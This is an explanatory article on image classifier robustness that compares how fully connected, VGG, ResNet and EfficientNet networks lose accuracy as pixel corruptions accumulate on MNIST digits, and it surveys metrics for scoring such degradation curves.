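# How image classifier architectures lose accuracy as pixel corruptions accumulate

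## Four families of image classifier and what pixel corruption means

Image classifiers, programs that assign a label to a picture, lose accuracy when the picture's pixels change, and some designs lose it sooner than others. For example, ResNet-50, a widely used network, correctly labels a handwritten digit drawn in white on black, but returns the wrong digit when some of the image's pixels are inverted, leaving white specks in the background or dark gaps in the stroke. *Architectural Resilience to Foreground-and-Background Adversarial Noise* (Cheng and Hu, 2020) shows several such failures. They are partly explained by how a network processes pixel values, which varies considerably between networks.

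### From a grid of numbers to a label

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one per pixel, running from 0 for black to 255 for white. A colour image has three such grids, or channels, for red, green and blue. A classifier is a function f that takes an image x and returns a label. A neural network computes a score for every possible label and returns the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, using images with known labels. Test accuracy is the probability that f(x) = y for a new image x with true label y. Experimenters estimate it as the share of correct answers on images they kept out of training. Clean accuracy is test accuracy on unaltered images.

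Two image datasets recur in this field, MNIST and ImageNet. MNIST consists of 70,000 handwritten digits of 28×28 pixels. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes ImageNet, the photographic benchmark. ImageNet's standard classification task has 1,000 categories, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images, and most studies report accuracy on the validation images. VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet were designed for ImageNet and normally take a colour crop of about 224×224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers. Cheng and Hu doubled the width and height of each MNIST digit to 56 pixels, which gives 3,136 numbers per image.

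Most layers in these networks have the form g(Wu + b), in the notation of *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015). The layer multiplies its inputs u by weights W, adds offsets b, and applies a simple nonlinear function g, usually the rectifier, or ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The families differ in which inputs feed which outputs.

### One hidden layer that sees every pixel

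Cheng and Hu's fully connected network has a single hidden layer of 3,136 units, as many as there are pixels in the image. Each unit takes a weighted sum of every pixel, so about 9.8 million weights connect the image to the hidden layer. Inverting one pixel can change all 3,136 sums, each by the change in brightness times that unit's weight for that pixel.

The design does not encode which pixels are neighbours. If someone shuffled the pixels of every training and test image by the same fixed rule, the network could learn the task just as well. Any sensitivity to strokes and edges has to come from training, separately for each position on the grid.

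### VGG: small filters and repeated maxima

A convolution replaces these all-to-all connections with a small grid of weights, called a filter, that slides across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position using the same weights. Each filter's sums form a new grid, also called a channel, so a layer with 64 filters produces 64 channels. The stride is the number of pixels the filter moves between sums.

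Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, built the VGG networks almost entirely from 3×3 filters at stride 1. Each pixel not on the image's border falls under nine positions of each filter. The first layer has 64 filters, so the pixel contributes to 576 of that layer's roughly 3.2 million output values. It affects a wider area in later layers, because a value two layers up depends on a 5×5 patch of the image and a value three layers up on a 7×7 patch. Simonyan and Zisserman preferred three 3×3 layers to a single 7×7 layer because the stack applies the rectifier three times instead of once and needs fewer weights (27C² against 49C², for C channels in and out).

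VGG-19 has sixteen convolutional layers, in groups of two, two, four, four and four, and the number of channels rises from 64 in the first group to 512 in the last. Each group is followed by pooling, which replaces each small window of values with one value. VGG uses max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each 2×2 window. The five pooling steps reduce a 224-pixel side to 7.

Three fully connected layers finish the job. The first of them links 7×7×512 values to 4,096 units, and that one link accounts for about 103 million of the network's 144 million parameters. Counted by weights, then, VGG-19 is mostly a fully connected network that happens to receive its input from a convolutional one. (This matters when a comparison sets "VGG" against "fully connected" as though they were opposites.)

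### ResNet: adding the input back

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that a plain 34-layer network made more errors on ImageNet than a plain 18-layer one, 28.5% against 27.9%. The deeper network also did worse on its training images, so overfitting could not be the reason. In principle it could have copied the shallower network and let the extra layers pass their input through unchanged, but training did not find that solution.

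Their remedy was to let a group of layers compute only a correction, F(x), and to add the group's input back afterwards:

y = x + F(x)

The path that carries x around the layers is called a skip connection. In its basic form, it has no weights. Adding skip connections made the 34-layer network more accurate than the 18-layer one, reducing its error to 25.0% while the 18-layer network's error stayed at 27.9%.

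ResNet-50 begins with a stem, a 7×7 convolution followed by 3×3 max pooling, both at stride 2, which reduces the side of the grid from 224 to 56. Sixteen residual blocks follow. In each block, a 1×1 convolution mixes the channels at each position, without using neighbouring positions, and reduces their number. A 3×3 convolution then processes the remaining channels, and another 1×1 convolution increases their number again. Where a block changes the grid size or the number of channels, x and F(x) have different shapes, so the skip path carries a learned linear projection of x instead of x. After the last block, global average pooling replaces each 7×7 grid with its mean, and a single fully connected layer turns the means into scores. The network has about 26 million parameters, less than a fifth as many as VGG-19.

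Every convolution in a ResNet also comes with batch normalisation, the technique Ioffe and Szegedy introduced. For a value x in a given channel it computes

s · (x − m) / √(v + ε) + t

where m and v are the channel's mean and variance, ε is a tiny constant that keeps the denominator away from zero, and s and t are a scale and a shift that the network learns. During training m and v come from the small batch of images in hand. At test time they are fixed estimates from the training data, so the step becomes a plain linear function with constant coefficients. A noisy test image passes through constants that training set on other, usually clean, images. The original VGG-19 has no batch normalisation, though some later versions add it, and a study that reports a result for "VGG-19" may mean either.

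The original ResNet block applies a rectifier after the addition, which means that the skip path is not quite clear: each block clips the running total at zero. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, moved batch normalisation and the rectifier in front of each convolution, inside F, and left nothing after the addition. This is version 2, and ResNet-50V2 is the 50-layer network built that way. The total now unrolls into a simple sum. If x₀ is the output of the stem, the signal after L blocks is

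x₀ + F₁(x₀) + F₂(x₁) + … + F_L(x_{L−1})

so x₀ survives as a term of its own however many blocks come after it. (Strictly, this holds only between the few blocks that project x to a new shape.) In a plain network the corresponding expression is a long product of weight matrices.

Both versions use the same components in a different order. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the new order cut the error of a 1,001-layer network from 7.6% to 4.9%, but only from 5.9% to 5.5% for a 164-layer network. At 50 layers, one would expect the two versions to have nearly the same clean accuracy, so comparing them is a convenient way to test how the order affects accuracy under noise.

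### EfficientNet: thin ends, wide middle

Tan and Le (2019) developed the EfficientNet family from a small baseline network called B0. They found B0 with an automated search that gave each candidate network a combined score for its accuracy and the amount of computation it needed, then enlarged it to make B1 through B7. Cheng and Hu's comparison includes B1, which has 7.8 million parameters.

The building block comes from *MobileNetV2* (Sandler, Howard and colleagues, 2018). It is called an inverted bottleneck because it is thin at its ends and wide in the middle, the reverse of a ResNet-50 block. A 1×1 convolution expands the number of channels, sixfold in most blocks. A depthwise convolution then applies a separate 3×3 or 5×5 filter to each channel, and a second 1×1 convolution reduces the number of channels again. No rectifier follows this last convolution, because clipping negative values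 when there are few channels throws away information that no other channel holds. The block is attractive because splitting a standard 3×3 convolution into a depthwise step and a 1×1 step cuts its computation by a factor of eight to nine.

Tan and Le added one more component, from *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017). It averages each channel over the whole grid and uses the averages to compute a multiplier for every channel. So a changed pixel in one corner can slightly alter how much a channel is scaled everywhere else.

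EfficientNet also has skip connections, which join the thin ends of a block wherever the input and output have the same shape. Cheng and Hu therefore group EfficientNet-B1 with the two ResNets as residual designs and compare them with the non-residual VGG-19 and fully connected network. But B1 differs from ResNet-50 in many other ways. Its stem is a single layer of 3×3 filters, it shrinks its grids by strided convolution without max pooling, and it uses a smoother activation function than the rectifier. If B1 and ResNet-50 respond differently to noise, the presence of skip connections cannot be the reason, since both have them.

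What gave the family its name for efficiency is the rule for enlarging it. A network can grow in depth (more layers), in width (more channels) or in resolution (a larger input image). Tan and Le tie all of these to a single number φ, a rule they call compound scaling:

depth = α^φ, width = β^φ, resolution = γ^φ

subject to α · β² · γ² ≈ 2, with α, β and γ all at least 1

The three quantities are multiples of the baseline's. The squares in the constraint reflect how the arithmetic in a convolution grows. Doubling the number of layers doubles the arithmetic. Doubling the channels quadruples it, because each layer then has twice as many inputs and twice as many outputs, and doubling the side of the image also quadruples it, because there are four times as many positions. Total arithmetic therefore grows roughly as 2^φ. A small grid search at φ = 1 gave α = 1.2, β = 1.1 and γ = 1.15, for which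 the product is 1.92. Tan and Le checked the rule by enlarging B0 to between 1.8 and 1.9 billion operations. Enlarging all three dimensions together reached 81.1% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with about 79% for enlarging any one alone.

The networks people use follow the formula loosely. The TensorFlow model code at Code Climate sets B1 to a width of 1.0, a depth of 1.1 and an input side of 240 pixels, which is close to φ = 0.5 apart from the width. A Keras tutorial, CoCalc's *image classification efficientnet fine tuning*, describes the settings for the whole family as hand-picked. Cheng and Hu's digits, at 56 pixels a side, are less than a quarter as wide as the images B1 was designed for, so their experiment provides little evidence about the resolution part of the rule.

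### Average damage and worst-case damage

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, give the two definitions that keep this subject in order. A corruption is a change to an image made without reference to the classifier under test, such as random noise or blur. Let C be a collection of corruptions, each with a probability that approximates how often it occurs. Corruption robustness is expected accuracy over that collection:

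E[ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

with the expectation over corruptions c from C and the probability over test images. Adversarial robustness replaces the average with a minimum:

min P( f(x + δ) = y ), over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ₚ < b

Here δ is the change to the pixel values and b is the limit on its size. The subscript p determines how to measure that size. With p = ∞, b limits the largest change to any single pixel, and with p = 0, it limits how many pixels may change. As Hendrycks and Dietterich write the formula, the same δ applies to every image. In research on attacks, the adversary can more often choose a different δ for each image, which can only lower accuracy or leave it unchanged.

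The two quantities can differ greatly. If a 56×56 digit has exactly one pixel whose inversion flips the network's answer, inverting a random pixel leaves the answer correct 3,135 times out of 3,136, while an adversary who may invert one pixel succeeds every time. A high score against random noise therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to attacks. But if no change within the budget can fool the network on a given image, no random change within that budget can either.

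Cheng and Hu call each pixel inversion an "attack" and refer to adversarial noise. But their rules select pixels based only on the image (for example, any white pixel or any pixel on an edge), without using information from the network. Cheng and Hu are therefore measuring corruption robustness, and "perturbation step" is a safer name for one application of a rule. Their four rules are four different choices of C, and a network that is robust under one may not be robust under another.

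## How pixel changes are made to accumulate and how the damage is measured

A degradation curve plots a classifier's accuracy against the amount of damage in its test images. An experimenter needs a rule that damages an image a little more at each step, and usually summarizes each curve as a number to compare two networks. The damage rule and the method of summarizing can each change which network ranks higher.

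### Four rules for changing a pixel

Cheng and Hu build all their noise from two formulas. Let b be a pixel's brightness on the scale from 0 to 255, and let c be a positive constant. A bright pixel turns dark by

int((255 − b) / c)

and a dark pixel turns bright by

int(255 − b / c)

where int drops the fractional part. With c = 1, both formulas reduce to 255 − b, as in a photographic negative. With a larger c, the new value lies closer to pure black or pure white than a plain negative would put it. The four rules differ in which pixels they may change and in the value of c.

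| Rule | Pixels it may change | Formula | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixel inversion | All | int((255 − b)/c) if b > 127, otherwise int(255 − b/c) | 1.25 |
| White to black | b > 0 | int((255 − b)/c) | 2 |
| Black to white | b < 100 | int(255 − b/c) | 2 |
| Edge alteration | Any pixel with a neighbour, diagonals included, on the other side of 127 | Same as random inversion | Not stated; presumably the default, 1.25 |

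Each perturbation step applies the formula to one of these pixels, chosen at random. On the enlarged digits, a step changes a 2×2 square, which corresponds to one pixel of the original 28×28 image. For simplicity, the counts here refer to the 784 original pixels. Cheng and Hu recorded accuracy after every ten steps, up to 200.

Random inversion is the control. The other rules imitate defects in real writing. Changing white pixels to black imitates paint that chips and fades, changing black pixels to white imitates specks scattered over the background, and altering edges imitates bad handwriting, with strokes that are too thin, too thick or uneven.

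Cheng and Hu count any pixel with b > 0 as "white", including pixels that are almost black. They first used b > 100. After 20 or more steps, an outline of the digit appeared in grey pixels that the rule could not change, and the network often misclassified the digit even though it seemed obvious to them. They then lowered the cutoff to zero.

### Why equal steps are not equal doses

Under random inversion, the first hit changes a pixel of brightness 200 to (255 − 200)/1.25 = 44. The second gives 255 − 44/1.25 = 219.8, which int truncates to 219. Two more hits give 28 and then 232. The pixel alternates between dark and bright, and its distance from the nearest extreme shrinks by about a fifth with each hit, from 55 below white to 44 above black, 36 below white, 28 above black and 23 below white. With c below 1, these distances would grow and the image would drift towards grey.

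A second hit on the same pixel nearly undoes the first, which matters for the dose. If the pixel starts at exactly 0, as most pixels in an MNIST digit do, the second hit undoes the first completely.

Cheng and Hu count steps and do not report how many pixels end up different. The dose figures that follow are the present author's own calculations from the published rules, on the assumption that each step draws its pixel afresh. After k draws from N pixels, the expected number of pixels hit at least once is

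N · (1 − (1 − 1/N)^k)

and the expected number hit an odd number of times, and so left inverted, is

(N/2) · (1 − (1 − 2/N)^k)

For random inversion, N is 784. After 200 steps, about 177 distinct pixels have been hit, and about 157 of them are inverted. The other 20 were hit an even number of times, so they look much as they did at the start. The first 100 steps leave 88 pixels inverted, and the second 100 add only 68.

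White to black draws from a much smaller pool of pixels. An average MNIST digit has about 150 pixels above zero, fewer than the 200 steps. Even if every pixel stayed in the pool, about 111 of the 150 would be hit at least once. In practice, a fully white pixel drops to 0 when hit and can't be chosen again, so the remaining hits fall on fewer pixels.

Each hit replaces a pixel's value b with int((255 − b)/2), so repeated hits move the grey pixels along the stroke's edge towards 85, where (255 − 85)/2 = 85. A pixel at 200 goes to 27, then 114, 70, 92, 81, 87, 84 and finally 85, where it stays. A faint pixel at 10 goes to 122 on its first hit and then converges on 85 too. So if the program matched the published formula, "white to black" turned only pixels at 254 or 255 permanently black, brightened every pixel below 85 that it hit, and pushed the greys towards a uniform dark grey. Lowering the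 cutoff to zero would then have changed the grey outline without removing it.

The black-to-white corruption has none of these complications. One change takes a pixel from below 100 to 205 or higher, which permanently removes it from the pool. As a result, 200 steps whiten 200 different pixels, less than a third of the background.

| Steps | Random inversion: pixels left inverted | White to black: foreground pixels hit (at least) | Black to white: background pixels whitened |
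|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 40 | 38 | 35 | 40 |
| 100 | 88 | 73 | 100 |
| 200 | 157 | 111 | 200 |

Edge alteration is harder to calculate because each change can affect which pixels are eligible for the next one. Turning a white pixel at the edge of a stroke black makes the white pixels behind it edge pixels, and turning a black pixel just outside the stroke white does the same to its outer neighbours. If the program finds the edges again at every step, the noise spreads inward and outward from the outline, and the program can also change an altered pixel back to its original colour.

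The step count is still a fair axis for comparing two networks under one rule, since both receive the same kind of images at each step. It is less suitable for comparing rules, because the same number of steps can change very different amounts of the stroke. After 200 steps, white to black has changed about three-quarters of the stroke, while random inversion has inverted about a fifth of it. Under random inversion, part of any flattening towards the right of a curve comes from steps that cancel earlier ones.

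### Two curves that cross

Black-to-white noise is the cleanest rule for trying out the measures because its doses are equal. Here are the accuracies, in per cent, that Cheng and Hu report for two of their networks.

| Steps | 0 | 10 | 40 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 98.70 | 96.98 | 85.99 | 46.02 | 13.28 |
| ResNet-50 | 99.20 | 95.72 | 81.59 | 70.92 | 51.25 |

The simplest measure is accuracy at a fixed dose, A(k). Someone who tested only at 40 steps would call EfficientNet-B1 the more robust network, by 4.4 points. Someone who tested only at 100 would prefer ResNet-50 by 24.9 points. Straight lines between the measured points put the crossing near step 49. The lead at 40 steps is not an accident of which digits were in the test set, because with 10,000 of them the standard error of each accuracy is below 0.4 points. (Retraining the networks could still move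 the curves by more than that.)

A second measure is the dose at which accuracy falls to a chosen level, usually 50%. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) finds this dose by drawing a straight line between the two nearest measured points. On the digits, this gives 94 steps for EfficientNet-B1. ResNet-50 is still at 51.25% after 200 steps, so the experiment gives only a lower bound of 200 steps for it. The choice of level matters as much as the choice of dose did before. At 90% instead of 50%, the order reverses, with EfficientNet-B1 lasting 29 steps and ResNet-50 only 22.

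*A Suite of Incremental Image Degradation Operators for Testing Image Classification Algorithms* (Swingler, 2022) expresses the half-accuracy dose as the share of pixels changed, which is easier to compare across image sizes than a number of steps. *CNS-Bench* (2025) defines a similar measure for single images, the failure point, which is the smallest shift at which a classifier gets a particular image wrong. Failure points can make a network look worse than its accuracy curve does, because under random noise the network may misclassify an image at one step and classify it correctly at the next.

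The third measure is the area under the curve, which averages accuracy over all doses up to some maximum K:

(1/K) · ∫₀ᴷ A(k) dk

An area uses the whole measured curve, but someone still has to choose the endpoint, K. With straight lines joining the five measured points and K = 200, EfficientNet-B1 averages 53.2% and ResNet-50 averages 71.6%. At K = 40, EfficientNet-B1 is ahead, with 93.1% against 90.9%, and it stays ahead until K reaches about 70.

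One way to avoid choosing an end is to continue until the classifier is useless. *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness* (2019) defines the Accuracy-Robustness Area, the area between a classifier's curve and that of a naive classifier. If accuracy declines smoothly from its clean value A₀ to the naive value N at dose S, the area is roughly a triangle:

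½ · S · (A₀ − N)

For a network with 68.4% clean accuracy, a naive accuracy of 10% and S ≈ 0.07, the triangle gives 0.0204 and the full calculation gives 0.0197. The doses there are sizes of adversarial perturbations, but subtracting the naive accuracy is useful for random noise too. Guessing among ten digits is right about 10% of the time, so EfficientNet-B1's 13.28% at 200 steps is only about 3 points above chance. Those last few points are weak evidence of a network's robustness, yet an area computed without the subtraction counts even the 10% floor as accuracy.

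Crossing curves are common enough in research on attacks that Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, made them their main subject. Their robustness curve gives, for each ε, the share of test points that some change of size at most ε causes the network to misclassify:

R(ε) = P( there is an x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y )

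where d measures the distance between two images. They compared four networks with different kinds of robust training on CIFAR-10. At ε = 1/255, a network trained on adversarial examples had the lowest error of the four, 38%. At 4/255, a network trained with a special robust loss was ahead of it, 57% against 68%. At 8/255, the adversarially trained network was the worst of the four, at 92%. Risse and colleagues also proved that for any two disjoint sets of thresholds, one can construct data and two classifiers such that one classifier wins at every threshold in the first set and the other at every threshold in the second. Of 22 conference papers on adversarial robustness that they checked, 12 reported a single threshold. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) likewise treats the whole curve as the main tool for evaluating robustness, with the proviso that practical attacks can only estimate it.

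### Choosing the range of damage

For an area to be comparable between kinds of noise, the horizontal axis needs a common meaning. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, replaced the corruption's own parameter with an estimate of how much visual information the corruption destroys. They used an image quality measure called visual information fidelity, or VIF, and defined the visual change between an image x and its corrupted version x′ as

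v = max(0, 1 − VIF(x, x′))

which runs from 0 for an intact image to 1 for one with no usable information left. Their robustness score is the average accuracy over v, with every value between 0 and 1 counting equally. In practice they corrupt images with randomly chosen parameters, measure v for each, compute accuracy at each value of v, fit a smooth curve that can only fall, and take the area under it.

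This exposed a gap in ImageNet-C, the standard corruption benchmark of Hendrycks and Dietterich, which applies 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images at five severity levels each. Shen and colleagues found that its Gaussian noise covers only 44% of the range of v, with almost nothing below 0.5, so the benchmark largely misses accuracy lost at lower values. Its impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, covers 39%. The gap affected rankings. For example, two ResNet-50s with different robust training had nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise but different areas over the full range.

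They also showed corrupted images for a fifth of a second each to 7,718 people and compared the human curve with each network's. One of their indices is

1 − (area by which the human curve lies above the network's) / (area under the human curve)

which equals 1 only if the network matches or beats people at every level of damage. A companion index measures the reverse, the area by which the network lies above people, divided by the area under the network's own curve. Keeping the two apart makes sense when curves cross, because a network's lead under heavy noise then cannot cancel a deficit under light noise. The method has a limit of its own: VIF applies only to changes at the level of pixels, so it cannot place rotations or other geometric changes on the same axis.

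### Dividing by a reference network

Hendrycks and Dietterich kept the fixed severity levels and dealt with unequal difficulty differently. Fog hides an object more than a change of brightness does, so a plain average of error rates would give fog more influence. They divide by the errors of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. If E(s, c) is a classifier's error rate on corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

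CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

with both sums over the five levels. The mean of CE over the 15 corruptions is the mCE, usually given as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better.

A network can get a low mCE merely by being accurate on clean images and then losing as much as any other. Relative mCE therefore counts only the added errors:

Relative CE(c) = Σₛ (E(s, c) − E_clean) / Σₛ (E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet,clean)

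The two measures can disagree. For example, suppose steps 10, 40, 100 and 200 of black-to-white noise on the digits are four severity levels, and Cheng and Hu's fully connected network is the reference. ResNet-50's errors sum to 100.5 points and the reference's to 108.0, so ResNet-50's corruption error is 0.93, better than the reference. But the fully connected network has a clean error of 2.88%, against 0.80% for ResNet-50. After subtracting clean error at each level, the sums are 96.5 for the reference and 97.3 for ResNet-50, whose relative score is therefore 1.01, slightly worse than the reference. Both scores are valid because ResNet-50 makes fewer errors in total under this noise but loses slightly more accuracy relative to its performance on clean images.

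Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline could replace AlexNet, even one that is always wrong. Any baseline does make corruptions comparable, but the choice affects how much each corruption counts, because an error adds more to the score on a corruption where the baseline makes few errors. Each published score also depends on the baseline used. In *uTHCD-C*, a benchmark of handwritten Tamil characters, Preethi, Meeradevi and Arun Prakash (2026) divide by the errors of VGG-16 with batch normalisation, so an mCE of 0.75 there is not equivalent to an mCE of 75 on ImageNet-C, where the divisor is AlexNet's errors.

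*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026), which concerns time-series prediction, objects to reference networks on the grounds that a score for comparing architectures should be intrinsic to the model under test. One alternative it uses is the ratio of a model's error under damage to its own clean error. This ratio is badly misleading for very accurate classifiers because it mostly reflects how close to zero the clean error was. At 200 black-to-white steps, ResNet-50's error is 61 times its clean error, and the fully connected network's is 21 times. By that score the fully connected network would be almost three times as robust, although it classifies only 40% of the digits correctly, compared with 51% for ResNet-50.

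Ratios of accuracies are steadier here. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, define robustness to a corruption as

R = A_corrupted / A_clean

which at 200 steps gives 0.52 for ResNet-50 and 0.41 for the fully connected network. Neither kind of ratio takes account of the floor. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, do so for models that answer written questions about pictures, by dividing the loss of accuracy by the gain that the picture provides in the first place:

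(A_clean − A_corrupted) / (A_clean − A_no image)

A score of 100% means the corruption has removed all the benefit of seeing the picture. When that benefit is small, the score becomes erratic. On a reasoning test, one model gained only 7.1 points from seeing the pictures, and its average score was −6.8%, which would mean that damaging the pictures helped.

Averaging over corruptions raises another problem, since some corruptions are nearly duplicates. Laugros and colleagues measure this by training three copies of a network: one on clean images, one with corruption 1 added to its training images and one with corruption 2 added. Write R₂(m₁) for the robustness to corruption 2 of the network trained on corruption 1, and so on. The overlap is

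max{ 0, ½ · [ (R₂(m₁) − R₂(clean)) / (R₂(m₂) − R₂(clean)) + (R₁(m₂) − R₁(clean)) / (R₁(m₁) − R₁(clean)) ] }

The overlap score for two corruptions equals 1 when training on either corruption helps as much as training on the other, and 0 when neither kind of training helps against the other corruption. In ImageNet-C, the three kinds of noise, the four kinds of blur and pixelation overlap heavily, so eight of the 15 terms in the mCE measure related kinds of robustness. Four ResNet-50s with extra training for robustness reduced their corruption error by 10 to 22 points on those eight corruptions, but by only 5 to 10 points on the other seven. The separate scores for the three noise types are more informative than the mCE about pixel noise alone.

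### Rank, probability and flipped answers

Accuracy records only whether the top answer is right. Swingler adds two profiles that use the rest of the output. The rank profile is the average position of the correct label when the network's labels are sorted by probability, with 0 for first place. The probability profile is the average probability that the network assigns to the correct label:

rank(k) = mean of r(x_k), probability(k) = mean of p_y(x_k)

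where x_k is a test image after k steps, r is the position of its correct label y and p_y is that label's probability. With ImageNet's 1,000 labels, a network that has lost all information about the image would have an average rank of around 500. Rank can thus separate a network that puts the right label second from one that puts it three-hundredth, though accuracy scores both as wrong. With ten digits it has much less room to vary.

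Predicted probabilities are harder to compare between architectures, because one network may usually give its top answer 99% and another 70% even when the two are equally accurate. Hendrycks and Dietterich left probabilities out of their measures for this reason. A fall in the probability profile is therefore better evidence of how one network degrades than of which of two networks degrades more.

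Their own addition is the flip probability, which measures whether answers stay the same, right or wrong. They made sequences of more than 30 slightly different versions of an image. For m sequences of n images each, it is

FP = (1 / (m(n − 1))) · Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[ f(xⱼ) ≠ f(xⱼ₋₁) ]

where i runs over the sequences, j runs from 2 to n within each one, and the bracket counts 1 when two successive answers differ and 0 otherwise. For noise, each of their images is a fresh disturbance of the clean one, so they compare every answer with the answer to the first image instead. Dividing FP by AlexNet's value gives the flip rate. They also define a distance that penalises reshuffling among a network's five most probable labels.

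Cheng and Hu's rules build each image on the one before, so the version of flip probability that compares successive images would suit them, although they did not report it. It would show how often a network changes its answer, which accuracy does not measure. A network that calls a certain 8 a 3 at every step has a flip probability of zero and an accuracy of zero on that digit. Another network might alternate between 8 and 3, changing its answer at every step but being right half the time. On Gaussian noise, Shen and colleagues found that one network was more accurate than another but agreed less often with its own answers on the clean images.

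### What a severity level means

Benchmarks such as ImageNet-C replace the step count with levels from 1 to 5, which invites the reader to treat level 3 of one corruption as equal to level 3 of another. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, tested that by measuring the distortion at each level. One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, in decibels:

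PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

where MSE is the mean squared change in pixel value, so a lower PSNR means more distortion. At level 3, JPEG compression left photographs at 26.7 dB and frost at 9.7 dB, roughly a fiftyfold difference in squared error. The levels of one corruption are not evenly spaced either: impulse noise goes from 20.0 to 17.0, 15.2, 12.5 and 10.4 dB. Some do not even rise in order. Glass blur is slightly weaker at level 2 than at level 1 by this measure, and elastic distortion drops sharply in strength between levels 2 and 3.

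PSNR measures how much each noise level changes an image, but it does not make the levels equally difficult, as Becker and colleagues acknowledge. When k of a digit's 784 pixels change from pure black to white, the PSNR is 10 · log₁₀(784/k). It falls to 10.4 dB, the PSNR of the harshest impulse noise in ImageNet-C, at about 71 steps. At 100 steps, a digit therefore has a larger mean squared error than a photograph with that impulse noise, yet ResNet-50 still classifies 71% of the digits correctly.

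Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) had the same limitation in *AegisBench*, a test of programs that find missing people in drone images. They required each corruption to move a specified image statistic in a set direction from level to level, and checked the statistic's average on 20 images. This puts the levels of each corruption in order but doesn't make them comparable between corruptions. At the highest level, simulated smoke and dust reduced contrast to almost the same value, 0.048 and 0.049, but one detector still found 39% of the people in smoke and only 6% in dust.

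Saxena and colleagues report an even larger mismatch between how severe a corruption looks and how much it reduces accuracy. Averaged over nine models, their mildest glass blur lowered accuracy by 8.1 points and their strongest darkening lowered it by 1.6, though a person would judge the darkening to be more severe.

In uTHCD-C, a higher severity level does not always mean more damage. Preethi and colleagues thin a character's strokes to a skeleton and then thicken them with a square whose side is 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 pixels at the five levels, so levels 4 and 5 are identical and that setting counts twice in the sum. Their scaling corruption resizes a 64-pixel image to 128 pixels and back at level 1, and to 64 pixels at level 2, which does very little. Their impulse noise corrupts pixels with probability 0.03, 0.06, 0.12, 0.18 and 0.25. Stating the noise as a share of pixels lets a reader compare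 it with another experiment on pixel noise without relying on the level numbers.

### Which properties a score should have

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, started from the other end and wrote down what a robustness score ought to satisfy before choosing one. Their models produce an embedding, a list of numbers that represents an image, scaled to length 1. The score measures how far the embeddings of an image's damaged versions spread out, with higher values for less robust models. They require five properties:

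- The score lies between 0 and 1.
- Allowing more kinds or degrees of damage never makes a model look more robust.
- The score is 0 if damage leaves the embedding unchanged.
- The score is 1 if the embeddings of some set of damaged versions spread so evenly that they sum to zero.
- Rotating all embeddings together does not change the score.

Two natural candidates for the score lack the fourth property. Suppose three damaged versions have embeddings that point in directions 120 degrees apart. The embeddings sum to zero, so the score should be 1. A score based on the largest angle between any two embeddings gives (1 − cos 120°)/2 = 0.75, and one based on the largest distance gives the square root of that, about 0.87. The radius of the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings is 1 in this case, and Liu and colleagues prove that this radius has all five properties.

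The last property makes no sense for a classifier's accuracy, but the first two do. An mCE has no upper limit, and the weakest network in uTHCD-C scores 1.85. Every score that averages over doses violates the second property, because adding very mild levels to a test raises average accuracy and makes an unchanged network look more robust. Only a score based on the worst result avoids this problem, but it ignores results at lower doses.

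Liu and colleagues found that five evenly spaced JPEG compression settings brought their score close to its final value, whereas randomly chosen settings took about 20. Cheng and Hu's 20 evenly spaced measurements are therefore probably enough for a smooth curve, but their printed table lists only a few values, with a gap of 60 steps where the EfficientNet-B1 and ResNet-50 curves cross.

*Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026), a benchmark for models that estimate physical quantities from unreliable sensors, reports three scores because no single one has every desirable property: average performance over all severities, that average relative to clean performance, and the severity at which a model becomes no better than always predicting the mean. On black-to-white digits, the first two scores favour ResNet-50. Its average accuracy, as found above, is 71.6%, compared with 53.2% for EfficientNet-B1,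 and the averages relative to clean accuracy are 0.72 and 0.54. The third score does not separate the networks, because neither quite falls to the 10% floor within 200 steps. None of the three scores shows that EfficientNet-B1 was ahead for most of the first 49 steps.

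## Five architectures compared on handwritten digits

Cheng and Hu concluded that deeper networks are more robust to pixel noise, and that networks without skip connections are more robust than residual networks of similar complexity. Both conclusions rest on eight networks, and the published accuracies don't fit either one well. The clearest result is that, under most kinds of noise, VGG-19 lost less accuracy than the four networks compared with it.

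### Training and testing

Cheng and Hu trained all the networks on clean MNIST digits enlarged to 56×56 pixels. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, started at 0.01 and fell tenfold after every epoch (one pass through the training images). Training stopped once a network labelled 99% of the validation digits correctly. They exempted the fully connected network from this rule, and it labelled 97.12% of the test digits correctly.

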